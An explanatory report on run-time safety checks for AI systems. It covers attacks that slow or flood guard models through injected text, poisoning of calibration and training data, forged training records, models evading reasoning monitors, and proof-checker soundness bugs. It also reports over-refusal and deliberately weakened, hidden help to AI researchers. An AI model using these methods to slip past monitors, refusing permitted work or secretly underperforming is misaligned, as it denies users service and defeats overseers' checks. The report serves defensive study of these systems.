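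Delays add up when an agent takes many actions. A check that takes two seconds adds 100 seconds to a task with 50 actions, even if it never rejects anything. A chat service can run the check while the model is still writing, which hides much of the delay. An agent has to wait for the check before acting, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In a cascade, a flagged request also has to wait for the slower check.

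### Attacks that use the check

An attacker may want the check to reject other people's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested this in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), on the Llama Guard family of open filters and on models with built-in safety training, including ChatGPT models. Some simulated attackers could insert text into a victim's requests, for example by changing the prompt templates that an app stores on the victim's computer. Others could tamper with the examples used to train the model further. The victims' requests were harmless questions about general topics, programming, mathematics and logic.

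Inserting about 30 characters of text that wasn't obviously harmful made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of requests. In another test, 20 poisoned training examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests. The attacker in the first test could read the filter's parameters, as anyone can with an open filter. Someone who can edit a victim's prompt templates could also break the app directly, but a run of refusals is harder to recognise as an attack.

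If a check also covers outside material, an attacker might be able to get a victim's requests flagged without access to the victim's computer, for example by writing a web page that the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Prompt injections arrive the same way, which is a good reason to check this material.

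Another attack makes the check slow. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that reason about each action an agent proposes before allowing it. The researchers placed hostile text in material the agent would read, such as web pages and files. The checks then produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual across eight models. Six earlier attacks, designed to slow down language models in general, increased the number by at most 1.2 times.

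Zhou and colleagues also attacked four complete agent systems. The table shows the largest increase in delay for each.

| Type of agent | System | Peak delay, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | OSWorld | 18 times |
| Code | OpenHands | 36 times |
| Web | BrowserGym | 131 times |
| Several agents working together | LangGraph | 148 times |

A check that normally takes two seconds takes almost five minutes at 148 times the normal delay. When several agents share one check, a single poisoned document can delay all of them.

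If a check has a time limit, the operator must decide what happens when the check exceeds it. If the system fails open, letting the action go ahead unchecked, an attacker can get past the check by slowing it down. If it fails closed, blocking the action, the attacker can stop the agent from working. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to fail closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also favors failing closed, which protects integrity but gives up availability.

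Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models can be even easier to slow down. A linear probe doesn't have this weakness, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, whatever the text means. Neither does a short rule like the braking rule. A cascade that passes suspicious cases to a reasoning model can still be slow on those cases.

### What to do with a rejected request

The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does next.

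| Response | What the user gets | When it preserves availability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Only if the user can easily get the answer elsewhere |
| Second opinion from a slower check | An answer after a delay, if the second check accepts | The second check corrects most of the first one's mistakes and has capacity for every flagged request |
| Human review | A later answer, if the reviewer accepts | There are enough reviewers, and the answer is still useful when it arrives |
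| Fallback system | An answer from a simpler or safer system | The fallback is good enough for the flagged requests and can handle a sudden surge |

In the million-request example, suppose a second check receives the 5,095 flagged requests and rejects a tenth of the harmless ones and 95% of the attacks. The service would then refuse 500 legitimate requests a day instead of 5,000, and stop 90 attacks instead of 95. If people instead reviewed all the flagged requests at three minutes each, they would need 255 hours a day, or 32 full-time reviewers. They would see about 53 harmless requests for every attack, which makes attacks easy to miss.

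A fallback has to be safe for the request that looked dangerous. In the Simplex architecture, engineers ensure this by having the system switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For a language model, the fallback can be safer because it is less capable. A weaker model may answer a biologist's question adequately but be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

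### Flagged requests in deployed services

Anthropic uses this kind of fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. At launch, a separate classifier sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal.

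The 5% figure includes correct detections, so it isn't a false rejection rate. It is also an average over all users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have triggered the fallback in most work sessions. A retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests in August. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

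Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign cybersecurity requests that the company has its classifier block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, since an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

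One reported bypass reduced availability much more than the margin did. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

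Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users can now search for vulnerabilities with the model. The model's system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, intentionally blocking a vaccine researcher's request is not a false positive, even though a legitimate user gets no answer. The card also says these safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

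A model can also refuse requests without a separate check. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Models that handle harmful requests safely don't always refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that the model consistently gives harmless responses to harmful single requests and has one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

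Developers who build software on Anthropic's models have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refused request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, not an error. A program that looks only for errors could show its user a blank answer. If the fallback model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal. Anyone who can trigger many rejections at once might use up the fallback model's capacity, so that other users get refusals instead of fallback answers.

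Some refusals also cost money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if the classifier flagged biology, the development of advanced language models, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. The company measures few false positives in these categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

OpenAI has used both fallback and suspension. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how its coding tool, Codex, rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber-attacks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no percentage. For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI can suspend a customer's access while it reviews suspicious activity. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, so one person's activity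 could cut off everyone else using the company's app. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after warnings and a human review.

Both companies let some professionals verify their identity and then use the models with fewer restrictions. This helps with the base-rate problem, because a malware request from a verified security firm is much less likely to be malicious than the same request from an anonymous account. Verification also identifies the user, a step Papernot found missing from many learned systems in 2018. Legitimate users who can't or won't verify themselves get the stricter check.

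Anthropic originally planned to hide one of Fable 5's restrictions from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would give deliberately weakened help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

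### Abstention as a pretext

A provider can also use abstention as an excuse to avoid serving people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model reports low confidence for these people, so the system abstains and they face a complicated review or extra demands. Many give up, and a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual.

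Rabanser and colleagues show that a lender can do this without making the model less accurate. They retrained networks so that the right label was still the most probable one for the chosen group, but only narrowly. With two possible labels, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to the right one and 0.4 to the other. A system that abstains below 0.8 would withhold every such prediction.

In one test, the network predicted whether people would repay a loan. The researchers targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to improve their homes, who made up about 2% of the data. After the manipulation, overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8% and accuracy within the group went from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an audit of accuracy would have missed it.

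A proof that the lender ran its model correctly would miss it too, because the altered model really does compute the low confidence. What gives the manipulation away is that the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. An auditor can detect this with a reference set of past cases whose outcomes are known. The auditor sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes for each bin:

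gap = |share of correct predictions − average confidence|

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 applicants. For 960 of them, the model's average confidence is 0.95 and it is right in 912 cases, or 95%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.6 but it is right in 37 cases, so the gap is 0.325. Averaged over all applicants, the gap is only 0.013, which is why the audit tests every bin separately. In the loan experiment, the gap in the affected bin was about 0.11. In another experiment, where a network estimated people's ages from photographs and the researchers targeted white men, it was 0.33.

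The lender may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't rely on confidence scores that the lender reports without proof. The lender commits to its model and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the scores on the reference set came from that model and that every gap is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the network that estimated ages, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for 1,000.

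The audit can miss a group that is absent or rare in the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted cases, and detection became less reliable each time. Real uncertainty can also hide the manipulation. If the reference set in the example also contained 160 applicants who were hard to classify, and the model predicted 96 of them correctly with a confidence of 0.6, the bin would have 133 correct predictions out of 200. The gap would shrink to 0.065, which is below a limit of 0.1, so the audit would not flag it.

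A lender can fail the audit without being dishonest, since models often have poorly calibrated confidence for innocent reasons. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as grounds for further investigation. A lender that passes could still treat applicants unfairly, because the audit tests only the model's confidence. The lender also chooses the threshold for abstention and decides how to treat the people it sends to review, so it could set a higher threshold for some applicants or make their reviews slower. Applicants would also need separate evidence that the lender used the committed model for their own cases.

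This audit works for models that choose among fixed labels, when the auditor knows the right label for each reference case. It couldn't have exposed the hidden limits on Fable 5, because a weakened written answer has no confidence score or single right label. Those limits became public because Anthropic described them in the model's system card.

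## What the check itself must trust and how it is audited

Every check depends on something outside its own procedure. For example, the audit of the lender's confidence scores works only if the reference cases include the people the lender wants to turn away. A check's trusted base is everything that must be correct and untampered with for its result to be valid. An attacker who can't fool the procedure can attack any part of that base instead.

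A small procedure has fewer parts that can fail. In Sha's model, if a complex program works 90% of the time, a check one-tenth as complex, built with the same effort, works 99% of the time. A person can also read a short program, or a proof tool can verify it. When the braking rule rejects an action, a reviewer can redo the arithmetic to see why.

These benefits come from short code, but the code is often a small part of what the check relies on. DkNN, for instance, also relies on a huge table of stored examples.

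| Check | What has to be right | What an attacker gains by corrupting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Stored examples and labels, calibration data, the model's own representations | Wrong answers look well supported |
| Conformal or selective prediction | Calibration data | The check accepts almost anything |
| Randomized smoothing | The source of random noise | Certificates no longer hold |
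| Filter or probe on a language model | The filter's weights and training examples and, for a probe, the model's activations | Harmful text passes, or harmless text doesn't |
| Braking rule, shield or Simplex | Rule text, sensors, model of the surroundings, backup controller | An unsafe action satisfies the rule |
| Rules for agents | Rule text, interpreter, records of where each value came from | A forbidden action looks permitted |
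| Formal proof | The statement and its definitions, the proof kernel | A false or irrelevant theorem passes |
| Proof or re-run of inference | Committed weights, the verifier's hardware or the chip maker's keys | A provider gets credit for a model it didn't run |

Slight tampering with some of these items can disable the check. Suppose a conformal check has 750 calibration examples and rejects an input if its credibility is 0.05 or less. An attacker adds 39 examples with labels so wrong that they get the highest possible nonconformity score. Every new input now has a credibility of at least (1 + 39)/(789 + 1), or 0.0506, so the check rejects nothing.

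Randomized smoothing is vulnerable if the wrapper reuses the same 100 noise patterns. An attacker who knows them can search for an alteration that changes the label on the copies made with those patterns. The wrapper then certifies a wrong label that most other noisy copies might not get. Tests on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the votes on them look normal.

### When the check and the model fail together

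A check gives little protection if whatever misleads the model also misleads the check. An attacker can cause this without knowing that the check exists. Suppose they add 75 pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker, labelled "speed limit", to a car's training data, and the network learns to misread signs that carry the sticker. When such a sign appears on the road, DkNN looks for the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and may well find the attacker's 75. No neighbour then disagrees with the label "speed limit", so the label's credibility is 1, the highest possible value.

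Correcting the labels of the stored examples might not be enough, because the poisoned network's representations may still place the stickered sign among genuine speed-limit signs.

Monitors that read a language model's written reasoning also depend on the model they check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding was based largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors.

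The usual way to keep a check from failing along with its model is to separate the two. SE-ML's engineering guide *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs* recommends that a verifier share no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. Safety engineers had a similar requirement before machine learning became common in cars. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers may divide a strict safety requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. They must look for causes that could make both fail, such as a shared sensor or power supply. When the model and the check are both learned, shared training data is another possible cause.

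Following SE-ML's advice strictly would rule out DkNN and activation probes. That may be too strict for a probe used alongside another check. Anthropic's probe complemented a separate filter better than a second filter did, so checks with separate weights can still make the same mistakes. Operators can measure how often two checks fail on the same inputs, which is better evidence of their independence than a diagram of the components.

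### Evidence from the party being checked

A check may also rely on evidence that the checked party supplies. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SciCheck* when checking training rather than single predictions. One scientist claims to have trained a network by a published procedure, and another must check this. Honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, so the second scientist can't verify the claim by repeating the training and comparing the results.

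SciCheck has two layers. In the first, the scientist reports statistics about the gradient at every training step (the gradient is the list of numbers that tells the training program how to adjust each parameter). The verifier compares them with statistics from a reference run of their own. One of these, the effective signal, measures how consistently the gradient's entries point in one direction:

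η = (mean of the entries)² / (mean of the squared entries)

If a dishonest scientist flips the signs of a random share s of the entries, the squares don't change but the mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s. The effective signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, which is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%. The verifier rejects a run whose signal is below 40% of the reference. In the experiments, the verifier caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped, but at 10% it caught none for two of the three types of network.

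The statistics do little to expose a scientist who copies them. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a scientist who stops training early and fills in the rest of the record by repeating genuine statistics with a little noise added. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, each of three anomaly detectors ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A scientist could also submit statistics from a different, honest run.

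The second layer catches most of these fabricated runs by redoing part of the work:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and commits to the network's weights at the start and end of each one.
2. The verifier then draws k segments at random.
3. The verifier reruns each of these from its committed start, and rejects the run if any result is too far from the committed end.

If the scientist never computed a share s of the segments, the run passes a check of k segments with probability at most (1 − s)^k. When the verifier checks ten segments, that limit is 35% if a tenth of the run is fake and 0.1% if half of it is. To catch at least 95% of runs that are one-tenth fake, the verifier must check 29 segments. The measured pass rates were mostly close to these limits, though one partly computed segment passed because the verifier had to allow for rounding differences between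 honest runs.

The bound holds only if the scientist can't see the draws before committing to the whole run. If the verifier reveals the draws gradually, a scientist who has seen all k can safely fabricate the rest of the run. A backdoor planted in a single segment would probably go undetected, since the verifier would draw that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. The protocol as described also doesn't require the segments to form one run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and submit a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks of at most about 500,000 parameters and did not include an attacker who designed records to pass re-execution. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because of the reference run.

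### Faults in proof checkers

Proof kernels are the best case for a simple check, since their developers keep them small and experts examine them closely, but they still contain bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One such bug is enough to invalidate every guarantee the kernel provides, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

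Lean's developers fixed several bugs in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with help from an AI system. Lean accepted it because the kernel had skipped a check on certain arguments that a type's definition never uses, so a term of the wrong kind could get through. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the bug could also be used to get a false proof past comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

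The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one that the same proof exploited. The Lean developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two different bugs, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, has the kernel's bug because its developers ported that part of the code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it isn't really an independent implementation.

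The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for the August release, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list five soundness bugs including these two, and two of the five affected comparator. The September release, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, fixed three more issues found through adversarial testing with AI. Better tools for finding bugs help attackers as well as auditors. Training that rewards a model for proofs that Lean accepts could also reward it for exploiting such a bug, so a sound kernel matters most to people who check machine-written proofs.

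Other faults were outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits exploited a function that cuts up strings of text to make Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression program, by feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs. This exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs run on. The proof of the program had assumed that the runtime worked.

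The theorem's wording is also part of the trusted base. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing could meet. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but that list doesn't reveal such defects.

Checkers that other software relies on have similar faults. In *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, TBTL describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use cvc5 to verify zero-knowledge programs, so the bug could undermine confidence in those programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

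A checker can also create a new vulnerability for attackers to exploit. BPF lets users run small programs inside the core of an operating system, and some of these programs come with a proof that they are safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a formally verified checker for such proofs and compares it with an existing one, BCF. Three of BCF's bugs let a malformed proof make the checker read an invalid memory address, and a 180-byte proof was enough. Such an error in the core can interrupt service for everyone on the machine.

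### How people audit a check

Comparing BCF with a second checker, Keel, helped expose its faults. Both programs checked the same valid proofs after they had been altered at random. Keel's soundness proof means that any step BCF accepts and Keel rejects either reveals a bug in BCF or is a valid step that Keel doesn't support, and a person read each of these. This fuzzing found five bugs in BCF, two of which no other method had found. It also tests assumptions that Keel's proof can't cover, such as the compiler's correctness.

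Tests written by a checker's own developers are weaker evidence than independent reviews. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built a checker for the results of untrusted solvers. Six independent reviews examined the checker's formal rules, and four found faults, although the agents' own tests had all passed every time. In one case, two parts of the system read a specially written symbol differently, and the system certified a query that it should have rejected. The developers kept this attack as a permanent test case that the checker must reject.

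Lean Kernel Arena applies the same idea to many checkers at once. In late November 2026 it was running 36 of them on a shared collection that included 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97, but nine checkers accepted at least one. Some of the nine may be experiments that nobody relies on, but a user choosing a second checker would want to know which nine failed.

Auditors of a check on predictions also need records of what happened in use. SE-ML recommends logging every verdict, including acceptances, along with the input, the output, the model version and the time. A rise in rejections may mean that the inputs have changed or that someone is probing the system. Accepted cases matter because they include any bad answers the check missed. An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted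 answers are bad.

A random sample of 300 accepted requests isn't precise enough for rare attacks. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, only five of the roughly 995,000 accepted requests are attacks, so the sample would almost never contain one. The operator can instead submit 300 known attacks at regular intervals. A check that catches 95% of them will miss about 15. If an update lowers the catch rate to 90%, the misses will rise to about 30, which is a clear warning. These tests can't measure how the check handles attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

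Most of the direct evidence that audits work comes from proof checkers, where accepting a contradiction is certainly a fault. With a filter on a language model, reviewers have to judge whether each accepted answer was harmful, and competent reviewers may disagree. Auditors of shields and other run-time monitors can at least compare a verdict with what happened next, if the log records the vehicle's actual position as well as its sensor readings.
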